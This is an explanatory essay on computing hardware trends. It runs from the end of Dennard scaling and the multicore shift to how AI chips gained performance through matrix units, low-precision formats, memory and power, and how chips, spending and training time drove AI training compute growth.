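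Dennard and colleagues had already warned in their 1974 paper that leakage would not scale. They considered lowering the transistor's absolute temperature by the factor k, which for one generation with k = 1.4 means running a chip at about −60 °C instead of room temperature, but they rejected this and accepted the leakage. A forum comment headed *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* notes that a 1995 paper by Davari, Dennard and Shahidi, which gave scaling guidelines up to 2004, had a section on why the threshold voltage does not scale. Engineers knew about the limit for thirty years but were much less certain whether someone would find a way around it.

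### Intel's turn to several cores

Intel had reached the limit by May 2004. On 7 May, Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that the company had dropped Tejas, its next Pentium 4, and Jayhawk, a similar chip for servers. Intel would concentrate on dual-core chips, which have two complete processors, or cores, on one piece of silicon, and planned to ship them in 2005.

Intel gave differing reasons. A spokesman told IT World Canada that the chips had no engineering or manufacturing difficulties and that bringing forward the dual-core products made more business sense. But Paul Otellini, then Intel's president, blamed "thermal considerations", according to CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*. Tejas would reportedly have drawn around 100 watts, and Otellini said that Intel would have "run into a power wall", since nobody could ship desktop processors at 150 watts. The two accounts are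 compatible if Intel could have made Tejas but saw no future for its successors. At a fixed voltage, one more generation of higher clock speeds would have raised the power of a 100-watt chip of the same size to 196 watts. Otellini's explanation also fits what other companies were saying. The New York Times' *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* (2004) quoted IBM's Bernard Meyerson as saying that "classical scaling is dead".

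Two cores help because power falls faster than speed when a designer lowers the clock frequency and voltage together. A core running at 80 per cent of its former frequency and voltage uses 0.8 × 0.8² = 51 per cent of its former power. Two such cores use about as much power as the original core, and together they can do 1.6 times as much work. The gain depends on having enough work for both cores, and any single sequence of instructions runs 20 per cent more slowly.

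Clock speeds have barely risen since the mid-2000s. In the interview *The End of Moore's Law and the Future of Computers* (Pethokoukis and Thompson, 2022), MIT researcher Neil Thompson said typical chips ran at about 3 gigahertz in both 2004–2005 and 2022. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributed the stall mainly to power constraints. Many recent chips can exceed 5 gigahertz, but only in short bursts.

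### Amdahl's law

Until 2004, most programs ran faster on a new processor without any changes. To benefit from extra cores, programmers have to divide the work into parts that can run at the same time, and most programs contain some steps that have to wait for earlier ones. Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If a fraction p of a program's running time can be spread evenly over n cores and the rest cannot, then

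**speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)**

For a program that is 90 per cent parallel, p = 0.9. On 16 cores, the serial part still takes 0.1 of the original time and the parallel part takes 0.9/16 = 0.056. The total is 0.156, so the program runs 6.4 times as fast. Doubling the number of cores to 32 raises the speedup to only 7.8. As more cores are added, the speedup approaches a limit of 10.

The formula also gives the elasticity of speed with respect to the number of cores, which equals the parallel part's share of the program's running time on that many cores. It is 0.9 on one core, 0.36 on 16 and 0.12 on 64. If a chip maker uses every gain in density to add cores, each successive gain will therefore speed up this program by a smaller percentage, even if density keeps growing at the same rate.

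Amdahl's law assumes that the cores share the parallel work perfectly and that the program stays the same. Real programs often speed up less than the law predicts because they lose time to communication between cores. A user with more cores can also get a larger speedup than predicted by choosing a larger problem, in which the serial part is a smaller share of the work. Zhang (*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, 2022) notes that simple operations on vectors and matrices can in theory speed up in proportion to the number of cores, while a standard parallel sorting method cannot. AI chips mostly do matrix arithmetic, which is one reason they escaped much of the slowdown. Many companies did not escape it, and Thompson found that the loss of gains in clock speed held back their productivity.

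### Processor performance against density

The standard record of processor performance comes from Hennessy and Patterson's textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026). It tracks the fastest processors on SPEC's integer benchmark, a set of ordinary programs that work mostly with whole numbers. The table shows the chapter's performance growth rates beside density figures for the same years from Flamm, WikiChip and TSMC.

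| Period | Performance growth per year | Doubling time | Density growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years | 26% (nominal) |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | 26%, then 41% from the mid-1990s (nominal) |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | 27% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | 27–29% |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 years | 29% to 2020, then about 13% |

In the first period, performance and density grew at almost the same rate. Performance then grew much faster than density for 17 years and has grown more slowly than density since. Between 2003 and 2022, performance rose about 15-fold, going by the rates in the table, while density rose about 80-fold. If the 52 per cent rate had continued, processors in 2022 would have been about 190 times as fast as they were.

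Some of the growth lost after 2003 had come from better processor design rather than better transistors. Hennessy and Patterson estimate that better semiconductor technology, including better circuits, would by itself have raised performance by 35 per cent a year between 1986 and 2003. Better designs made chips 7.5 times faster by 2003 than technology alone would have, largely by finding instructions within a single program that the processor could execute at the same time. Performance doubled 10.3 times over the period, and design contributed 2.9 of those doublings, or 28 per cent. Designers were running out of instructions to execute in parallel just as Dennard scaling ended, so the slowdown after 2003 had two causes, and their effects cannot be neatly separated in the data.

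Pollack's rule is a rule of thumb that a core's performance rises with the square root of the number of transistors in it, which is an elasticity of 0.5. Zhang uses it to explain why performance once nearly doubled with each generation. Faster clocks contributed a factor of 1.4, and twice as many transistors contributed 1.41. Without faster clocks, only the second factor remains. Density growth of 27 to 29 per cent a year would then raise performance by roughly 13 or 14 per cent a year, and density growth of 13 per cent would raise it by about 6 per cent. Actual performance growth since 2015 has been 9 per cent a year, which is between these estimates. The agreement may be partly due to chance, because designers used many of the new transistors to add cores rather than to make each core larger.

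The more recent performance figures are also less exact than they look. Since 2007, the fastest scores have come from software that automatically spreads work over several cores, so single-thread performance (the speed of one sequence of instructions) has probably grown more slowly than the scores. SPEC has also replaced its benchmark several times, and Hennessy and Patterson link the versions using computers tested on two of them. The rate since 2015 is especially uncertain. In 2022 Thompson still put it at 3.5 per cent a year "by one measure", which means a doubling every 20 years. The higher estimate, a doubling every eight years, has the advantage of including newer processors, but both rates are a small fraction of 52 per cent.

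### Computations per joule

Once heat limits a chip, its performance depends on how much computing it can do with each joule of energy. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues found in 2010 that this quantity had been doubling about every 1.5 to 1.6 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law. Zhang recounts that Koomey later revised the doubling time to 2.6 years for the period after 2000.

In Dennard's formulas, the energy of one switching cycle is CV², which falls by a factor of k³ when voltage scales and by only k when it does not. With k = 1.4 and a new node every two years, energy would halve roughly every 1.3 years under Dennard scaling and every four years at a fixed voltage. Trend lines that Shape of Code fitted to measurements of individual transistors come close to this pattern, with energy halving every 1.3 years on the steeper line and every 3.2 years on the shallower one. Koomey's 2.6 years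 is somewhat better than a fixed voltage would allow, because voltage was still falling a little in those years and designers were learning to waste less energy, for example by switching off idle parts of a chip.

The match before the break is partly a coincidence. Voltage stayed at 5 volts for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, so the steady improvement in those years must have come from other changes, such as the move to CMOS. Koomey's data also had only about 20 points between 1980 and 2010.

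In *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data*, Sun, Agostini and colleagues (2019) collected specifications for 2,102 general-purpose processors and 1,929 GPUs released since 2000. They found that GPU FLOP/s per watt had doubled every three to four years, which is close to the rate expected if voltage stays fixed. Yet they concluded that Dennard scaling had broadly held until the most recent nodes, because GPUs made by TSMC used between 1.2 and 1.8 watts per square millimetre at most nodes.

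This conclusion does not follow. Cooling limits power per unit area, and designers stay within that limit whether or not transistors scale well, by holding down the clock speed or switching off parts of the chip. Sun and colleagues themselves credit such techniques. They also used each product's rated power, which may differ from what it draws in use. Under Dennard scaling, power stays constant while the clock speed rises by a factor of 1.4 at every node, but general-purpose processors had stopped getting that increase by 2005. GPU clock speeds did triple, from a low base of about 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz, but that was still below the 3 gigahertz that other processors had reached fifteen years earlier. Part of the GPUs' growth also came from using more power. The rating of the largest models rose from about 150 watts to 300 by 2010–2012 and mostly stayed there.

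### Computing before the transistor

Koomey took most of his early data from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) traces the cost and speed of calculation from clerks working by hand, through mechanical calculators, to microchips. Nordhaus found that performance had improved since manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard of comparison. Progress was slow until around the Second World War, when it abruptly sped up, and it remained fast from then on.

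Transistor scaling cannot explain that break. The first working transistor dates from 1947, and the first of the type used on modern chips from 1959. Early electronic computers, including ENIAC, begun in 1943, used vacuum tubes. According to Hennessy and Patterson, performance grew by about 25 per cent a year over the first 25 years of electronic computers, with major contributions from both better components and better designs. Computing was therefore already improving quickly when Moore made his projection in 1965. Shrinking transistors continued a trend that relays and vacuum tubes had started, and sustained it for far longer than either of them had.

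How reliable the series is depends on what it is used for. Nordhaus had to compare a clerk, a desk calculator and a microprocessor on one scale. Arithmetic is the natural choice, since all three can add and multiply, and later benchmarks can link one generation of computers to the next. But each link adds some error, and arithmetic speed is a poor measure of performance on many of the things people now do with computers, such as running a search engine.

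Total growth ranges from 1.7 trillion-fold to 76 trillion-fold, depending on the choice of standard. That is a factor of 45, but only 5.5 doublings out of a total of 41 to 46, so the average growth rate over the whole period is fairly secure. So is the acceleration in the 1940s, because no plausible choice of standard could produce a change that large. Smaller differences between consecutive decades are less reliable, since a change in the mix of tasks could account for them.

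## How AI chips kept improving as transistor scaling slowed

General-purpose processors have become only about 9 per cent faster each year since 2015, but AI chips, which are made in the same factories, have improved much more quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on computing and AI, estimates that AI chips' performance in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36 per cent a year, which doubles it every 2.3 years. Transistor density has grown by only about 13 per cent a year since 2020. Even if every gain in density produced an equal gain in performance, more than half of a 36 per cent annual improvement would have to come from other sources.

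### Matrix arithmetic and matrix units

A neural network spends most of its computing time multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Each number in the result is a sum of products that can be computed independently of the others. The parallel fraction in Amdahl's law is therefore close to one, and a chip can keep thousands of small arithmetic units busy at once. Nvidia's P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016, has 3,584 of these units. Each does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, so at 1.303 gigahertz the chip performs 3,584 × 2 × 1.303 billion, or about 9.3 trillion, operations a second.

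Matrix multiplication also needs little data for the amount of computation. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but involves only 3n² numbers, counting both inputs and the result. With n = 1,000, that is about 670 operations for every number the chip reads from memory or writes back.

In 2017 Nvidia added dedicated matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores. An ordinary arithmetic unit needs a separate instruction for each step, and fetching the instruction and its data can use far more energy than the arithmetic. A matrix unit multiplies and adds small matrices with a single instruction, which spreads this overhead over many operations.

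Comparing a chip's performance with and without its matrix units removes the effect of better transistors. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's V100 of 2017 does 31 trillion 16-bit operations a second without its matrix units and about 120 trillion with them, or about four times as many. The H100 of 2022 does about 130 trillion without them and 990 trillion with them, or more than seven times as many.

### Narrower numbers

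Chip designers have also shrunk the circuitry needed for each operation by using fewer bits per number. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes n² single-digit products. A hardware multiplier works in much the same way in binary, so its area grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, and halving the bits cuts the area to about a quarter.

For floating-point numbers the saving can be even larger, because only the significant digits go through the multiplier. The other bits hold the sign and the exponent, which sets the position of the point, and exponents only need to be added. A standard 32-bit number has 24 significant bits, including one that is implied, and a standard 16-bit number has 11. Moving from 32 bits to 16 therefore cuts the number of single-bit products from 576 (24 × 24) to 121 (11 × 11), a nearly fivefold reduction.

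A whole chip gains less from lower precision than its multipliers do. The wires and memory that carry and store the numbers shrink only in proportion to the number of bits, and designers keep the running sums at higher precision to stop rounding errors from building up. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the number of operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

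Neural networks tolerate this rounding unusually well. Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016) attributes this to backpropagation, the training method that repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its errors. The P100 could do two 16-bit operations in place of one 32-bit operation, which raised its peak speed to 18.7 trillion operations a second, according to Nvidia.

Newer chips support 4-bit numbers, which can represent only 16 different values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, compensates by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor. Each number then takes up 4 + 8/16 = 4.5 bits, a little over half the space of an 8-bit number. Nvidia claims that running a model in NVFP4 instead of 8-bit numbers often reduces its accuracy by less than about 1 per cent. Training is more sensitive to rounding, so developers often train with wider numbers.

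### More silicon, stacked memory and more power

Some of the improvement has come from using more silicon and electricity. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300, consists of two dies, each about the size of the reticle field. A link between them carries 10 terabytes a second, and software can treat the pair as a single chip. Together they have 208 billion transistors, 2.6 times as many as the H100.

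More arithmetic units are useful only if data reaches them in time. The P100 was the first GPU accelerator to use HBM2, a type of memory that stacks several DRAM dies right beside the processor. Thousands of tiny vertical connections run through the stack, and a thin slice of silicon underneath links it to the processor. Because the distances are so short, designers can use many more wires. The P100 moves 4,096 bits at a time, compared with 384 on its predecessor, the M40. Its memory bandwidth (the amount of data transferred per second) is 732 gigabytes a second, up from 288 on the M40. Blackwell Ultra reaches 8,000 gigabytes a second.

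AI chips also use more power than they used to. The standard plug-in version of the P100 uses up to 250 watts, while Blackwell Ultra uses up to 1,400, or 5.6 times as much. Nvidia cools its racks of 72 GB300 GPUs with liquid. Better cooling has let designers run more transistors at once than the cooling of 2016 would have allowed.

### Performance and price-performance

Epoch AI derived its growth rate of 36 per cent from its hardware database, which it says covers over 180 accelerators and relies mainly on manufacturers' datasheets. Its earlier analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), also found a doubling time of 2.3 years for 32-bit arithmetic on 45 chips. The 90 per cent interval was 2.1 to 2.6 years, or growth of 30 to 39 per cent a year, which gives an idea of the uncertainty.

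These rates are for arithmetic in a single number format. Matrix units and narrower formats brought further gains. With those gains included, performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI.

For price-performance, Epoch AI used estimates of what companies actually bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it calculated

**performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold ÷ total spending on them**

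The calculation covers 24 chip types and uses 2025 dollars. A trend line through the 12 quarters rises 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent.

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,980 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give the same score. This weighting stops a chip maker from appearing to double performance by halving the precision. But the score misses the gain for a developer whose model works as well with 8 bits as with 16, who gets twice as much useful work from the chip by using 8.

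The measured improvement depends heavily on how operations of different precision are counted. According to Epoch AI's overview, the H100 provides 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. Counting each of the H100's 8-bit operations as equal to one of the P100's 16-bit operations gives roughly that figure. Weighting operations by their number of bits gives about a ninefold improvement.

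Growth was also uneven. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only about 6 per cent a year because buyers mostly bought the H100, whose price fell slowly. It then grew at close to 100 per cent a year as the Blackwell generation took over. The data include only one major change of generation, so the 49 per cent trend is an unreliable guide to long-run growth. Between the first quarter and the last, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold, or about 40 per cent a year. The trend line is steeper because most of the increase came between late 2024 and mid-2025, with little growth before or after.

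Some of the increase also depends on 4-bit arithmetic. Blackwell Ultra, the GPU in the GB300, does 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, the same as the original Blackwell GPU in the GB200, but 15 quadrillion 4-bit operations instead of 10. This makes the GB300 about a third more cost-effective than the GB200 on Epoch AI's measure. A developer using 8-bit numbers gets about 12 per cent less arithmetic per dollar from the newer chip, although it has more memory. If the quarterly averages are recalculated using the GB300's 8-bit performance, growth between the first and last quarters falls from 40 to about 31 per cent a year. That is close to the longer-run trend in Epoch AI's overview, a doubling roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

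Google's and Amazon's own chips appear to provide much cheaper computing than Nvidia's. If the H100's price-performance at its 2025 price is set to 1, Nvidia's GB300 scores 2.33, Amazon's Trainium2 4.38 and Google's TPU v6e 5.88. Epoch AI prices each chip at what its owner paid. For an Nvidia chip, this includes Nvidia's high profit margin, while Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay only for production and their manufacturing partners' smaller margins. An outside customer would probably have to pay more for those chips. The gap therefore reflects differences in profit as well as technology, and a cut in Nvidia's margin would raise measured price-performance even if the chips stayed the same.

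### From the P100 to the GB300

The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation, and Epoch AI puts its performance at roughly 200 times the P100's. The factor of 200 uses the bit-weighted measure and the fastest format on each chip:

**(15,000 trillion × 4 bits) ÷ (18.7 trillion × 16 bits) = 200**

In plain 16-bit operations the ratio is about 130, and if every operation counts equally regardless of its width, it is about 800.

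A chip's performance is its transistor density, times its silicon area, times the work each transistor does per second. Nvidia gives the P100's area as 610 square millimetres, but describes Blackwell Ultra's two dies only as "reticle-sized". The standard reticle field measures 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, so two dies cover at most 1,716 square millimetres.

| | P100 (2016) | GB300, one GPU (2025) | Ratio |
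|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 15.3 billion | 208 billion | 13.6 |
| Silicon area | 610 mm² | about 1,716 mm² | 2.8 |
| Transistors per mm² | 25 million | about 121 million | 4.8 |
| Bit-weighted operations per transistor per second | about 20,000 | about 288,000 | 14.7 |
| Total bit-weighted performance | 299 trillion | 60,000 trillion | 200 |

The 200-fold improvement is roughly the product of a 4.8-fold increase in transistor density, a 2.8-fold increase in silicon area and a 14.7-fold increase in output per transistor. The result hardly changes if each die covers only 800 square millimetres, in which case density contributes a factor of 5.2 and area 2.6. Measured in doublings, density supplied about 30 per cent of the improvement, extra silicon about 20 per cent and greater output per transistor about half. At the P100's density, the GB300's silicon area would hold 43 billion transistors.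 If each produced as much output as a transistor on the GB300, performance would have risen about 41-fold.

Part of the factor of 14.7 comes from a faster clock. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell Ultra performs 80 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second with 20,480 arithmetic units, which implies a clock of about 2 gigahertz, 1.5 times the P100's. The additional 4-bit throughput contributes another factor of 1.5. That leaves a factor of about 6.5 for matrix units and other design changes, between the gains from matrix units of about four on the V100 and about seven on the H100.

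Price-performance improved about 37-fold over nine years, or 48 per cent a year. This is almost equal to the trend for chips sold since 2023, but it includes a one-time gain from the introduction of matrix units. Power consumption rose by nearly the same factor as price, so chips still use about as many watts per dollar of purchase price as before. In 16-bit arithmetic, operations per joule rose about 24-fold, or 41 per cent a year, close to the 40 per cent that Epoch AI reports for leading chips.

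### Nvidia's account of its own progress

Nvidia has published a breakdown that attributes much less of the improvement to manufacturing. At the Hot Chips conference in 2023, its chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that the company's GPUs had become a thousand times faster at AI inference (running a trained model) in ten years. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt, 2023), a post on Nvidia's blog, summarises the talk and describes a change from relying on ever smaller, faster chips to inventing new techniques for each processor.

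According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Outlines Jensen 'Huang's Law' of Computing*, Dally attributed a factor of only 2.5 to the move from 28 nm to 5 nm manufacturing. Sparsity, which skips multiplications by zero, contributed another factor of 2, leaving a factor of 200 for everything else. An article that StatNano (2023) reposted attributes a very large part of the gain to new number formats.

The thousandfold figure appears to be a ratio of peak speeds. Nvidia's K20X of November 2012 could do 3.9 trillion 32-bit operations a second, and the H100 can do 4 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, just over 1,000 times as many. This comparison counts an 8-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one and assumes that half the model's numbers are zeros in a pattern the chip can skip. If each operation is weighted by its number of bits and sparsity is excluded, the improvement is about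 127-fold.

According to the summary of his June 2026 lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally now puts the gain at 5,000-fold over 12 years and again attributes most of it to number formats, complex instructions, sparsity and packages with several dies. That figure corresponds to the Blackwell generation's 20 quadrillion 4-bit operations with sparsity. On the stricter measure, the gain is about 320-fold.

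Dally's factor of 2.5 still seems small next to the rise in density. Judging by the M40 and the P100, the density of Nvidia's large GPUs rose 1.9-fold from 28 nm to 16 nm. WikiChip's hypothetical chip is 4.6 times denser at 5 nm than at 16 nm, which brings the total gain to about 8.7-fold. Heat is the likely explanation, because with voltage nearly fixed, the energy of each switching operation falls only by the square root of the gain in density. The square root of 8.7 is 2.9, which is close to Dally's 2.5.

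The same reasoning applies when comparing the P100 and the GB300. Manufacturing contributed a factor of 4.8 if the limit is how many transistors fit on the chip, but only about 2.2 if the limit is how much power the chip can use. Both limits matter, and buyers relaxed the power limit by accepting chips that use 5.6 times as much power. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in crediting its own designs, since its competitors can buy the same manufacturing from TSMC. But even by the higher estimate, density accounts for less than a third of the doublings.

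### Memory bandwidth and realised performance

A chip reaches the peak performance listed on its datasheet only if every arithmetic unit has data to work on in every clock cycle. In training, chips typically reach between 20 and 70 per cent of this peak, according to estimates Epoch AI cited in 2023. The shortfall depends on the model's size, the software, how developers divide the work among chips and how quickly those chips exchange data.

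Memory is often the main obstacle. A simple model, known as the roofline model, gives the highest speed that a task can reach:

**operations per second = the smaller of peak performance and memory bandwidth × operations per byte**

To reach peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the P100 must perform about 26 operations for every byte it reads from memory, and Blackwell Ultra about 310. The ratio rose because Blackwell Ultra's arithmetic is about 130 times as fast as the P100's, while its memory bandwidth is only 11 times as high. Multiplying large matrices easily requires that many operations per byte, so training can come reasonably close to peak speed.

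Generating text requires the chip to read much more data from memory for each operation. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. When the chip serves a single user, it performs one multiplication and one addition for each 16-bit (two-byte) parameter, or one operation per byte. Blackwell Ultra would then perform 8 trillion operations a second, about 0.3 per cent of its 16-bit peak. Operators avoid most of this waste by processing many requests together, so that the chip uses each parameter it reads for all of them. But each request also needs its own memory, so memory capacity limits how many can run at once.

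Comparing Nvidia's H200 with the H100 largely isolates the effect of memory, because the two chips use the same processor die but the H200 has larger and faster memory. Peak arithmetic performance is identical, and the H200's memory bandwidth is 43 per cent higher. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the venture capital firm Wing VC, the H200 generates text up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100 with one version of Meta's Llama model. The additional memory probably explains why the gain exceeds the increase in bandwidth, since it leaves room for more simultaneous requests.

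Memory has long improved more slowly than arithmetic performance. A 2023 Epoch AI analysis found that memory bandwidth doubled about every four years and arithmetic performance every 2.3 years. Akash Network, a cloud computing company, cites a 2024 paper by Gholami and colleagues that similarly found arithmetic speed roughly tripled every two years while memory speed rose 1.6-fold. Bandwidth has improved more in recent generations, with each new one two to three times higher than the last, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*. But the delay before the first data arrive has not improved, and stacked memory does not shorten it.

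Real performance can also grow faster than peak performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the installed chips' capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks using software tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that includes memory and the links between chips.

Nvidia claims an even larger difference in a coding test, where its 72-GPU GB300 system ran up to 20 times as many simultaneous AI agents per megawatt as the H200. The GB300's peak 4-bit operations per watt are only 3.75 times the H200's 8-bit figure. The test result is Nvidia's own best case with one model, but larger memory and fast links among the 72 GPUs plausibly matter more for such work than arithmetic speed.

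### How much room is left

Epoch AI sees little or no room for common number formats to shrink further. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave only one bit per number. At 2 bits, a number can take only four values, and the shared scale factors would take up a larger fraction of the memory.

The gains from specialisation may be running out as well. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff argued that much of the benefit of a specialised chip comes from finding better ways to use a given number of transistors, and that these improvements diminish once the number of transistors stops growing. John Hennessy, co-author of the textbook that tracks processor performance, writes in lecture slides on Stanford's website that the first decade of specialised designs is nearly over and that most of the easy gains are gone. He thinks further progress will need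 new algorithms, models and chip designs as well as better manufacturing.

Nvidia's recent chips give this argument some support. In 16-bit arithmetic, the P100 did about 1,200 operations per transistor per second and the H100 about 12,400, a tenfold improvement in six years. Blackwell Ultra does about 12,000, so its 2.5-fold gain over the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic comes entirely from having 2.6 times as many transistors. It has more transistors mostly because it has a second die. At maximum rated power, it does only 25 per cent more 8-bit operations per watt than the H100.

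Nvidia used part of Blackwell Ultra's silicon to speed up 4-bit arithmetic and attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. A count of 16-bit operations misses both improvements, so it does not prove that designers have run out of ideas. But gains like the one in 4-bit arithmetic cannot continue for long.

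## What has driven the growth of AI training compute

AI chips' performance in 16-bit arithmetic has improved by about 36 per cent a year, but the compute used to train the largest AI models has roughly quadrupled every year. Developers made up most of the difference by using more chips and running them for longer. Better chips account for about a quarter of the growth, and denser transistors for less than that.

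### The compute identity

Training compute is the product of four quantities:

**training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time**

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. If 1,000 H100s, each with a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, run at 30 per cent of peak for two months, or 5.2 million seconds, they perform 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 5.2 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 operations. According to Epoch AI, customers can rent enough chips from cloud companies for a run of this order. The training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, was of the same order of magnitude.

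The formula holds by definition, so each factor has an elasticity of exactly 1, and the four together account for all of the growth.

### Epoch AI's decomposition

Epoch AI measured these factors for 63 models published since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. It excluded models made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing one. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the result varied.

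| | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | – |

The natural logarithms of the three growth factors are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.43, which add up to 1.29, so chip performance's share of the growth is 0.34 ÷ 1.29, or 27 per cent.

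Multiplying the three factors gives 3.65, well short of 4.17, because developers disclose different details about different models. For example, a model with a known number of chips but an unknown training time counts towards one trend and not the other. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three figures and fitted a trend to the product of those figures, it got 4.27.

Utilisation could also have closed the gap, since it rose about 1.1-fold a year and 3.65 × 1.1 is 4.0. But only 22 models had a utilisation estimate, and the result of 4.27 leaves little need for a fourth factor. Epoch AI omitted utilisation, which it calculated would account for about 7 per cent of the growth, with an interval from 0 to 12 per cent.

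The shares depend somewhat on the choice of models. If the analysis covers the five largest models at each date instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48 per cent of the growth in training compute. If it starts in 2017, chip performance grows faster, at 1.6-fold a year, probably because the earlier start captures more of the one-time switch to matrix units.

If chips had stopped improving in 2018 and developers had still used as many of them for as long, training compute would have grown by 4.17 ÷ 1.41, or about 3.0-fold a year. Multiplying the growth in the number of chips by the growth in training time instead gives 2.6-fold. Training compute would have doubled every eight or nine months instead of every six. After five years, the largest run would have been between a fifth and a sixth of its actual size.

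Transistor density had an even smaller effect. Nvidia's large GPUs became 4.8 times denser between 2016 and 2025, or about 19 per cent a year. Even if this entire increase had turned into performance, it would explain only about an eighth of the doublings in training compute. Higher density can also help indirectly by making chips cheaper, which lets developers buy more of them, but rising wafer prices have weakened that effect.

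According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. A dollar therefore bought about 1.43 times as much training compute each year as the year before, and higher spending accounted for 78 per cent of the doublings in compute. This is close to the 73 per cent that came from more chips and longer training in the decomposition, although the two estimates cover different models and years.

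### The stock of AI chips

Developers can only train on chips that have been made and installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents. This figure is the chips' total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of one H100. It counts chips delivered by the largest makers, including any that owners have since retired or not yet installed.

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the stock of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's ownership data.

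The stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. The computing power of chips sold each quarter rose about 6-fold in 2023, at the start of the AI boom, and has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times those of 2025, the stock would pass 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

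Growth in new capacity is roughly growth in spending times growth in performance per dollar. Capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, has been rising by about 70 per cent a year, and performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Together these imply that new capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in chip sales. On these figures, performance per dollar accounted for 43 per cent of the doublings, so improvements in chips matter more for the world's stock of compute than for the largest training runs. The exact split is uncertain. If performance per dollar grew by 30 per cent a year, the historical rate given by Epoch AI, new capacity would grow only 2.2-fold.

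Google's TPUs are a short-term example of computing power growing through both more chips and faster chips. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI. Their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. The increase in the number of chips accounted for 72 per cent of that doubling, and faster chips accounted for the rest.

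### Who uses the chips, and for what

The leading AI developers use less of this stock than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
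| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

They total about 6 million, less than half of what was running, assuming installation takes three months. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, run openly available models or serve smaller developers.

OpenAI's figure is among the firmest because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold over those two years. About four-fifths of the doublings therefore came from extra electricity, and the rest came from more computing per watt. But Epoch AI derived the computing power from the electricity figures and an assumed mix of chips, so the efficiency gain is partly an assumption.

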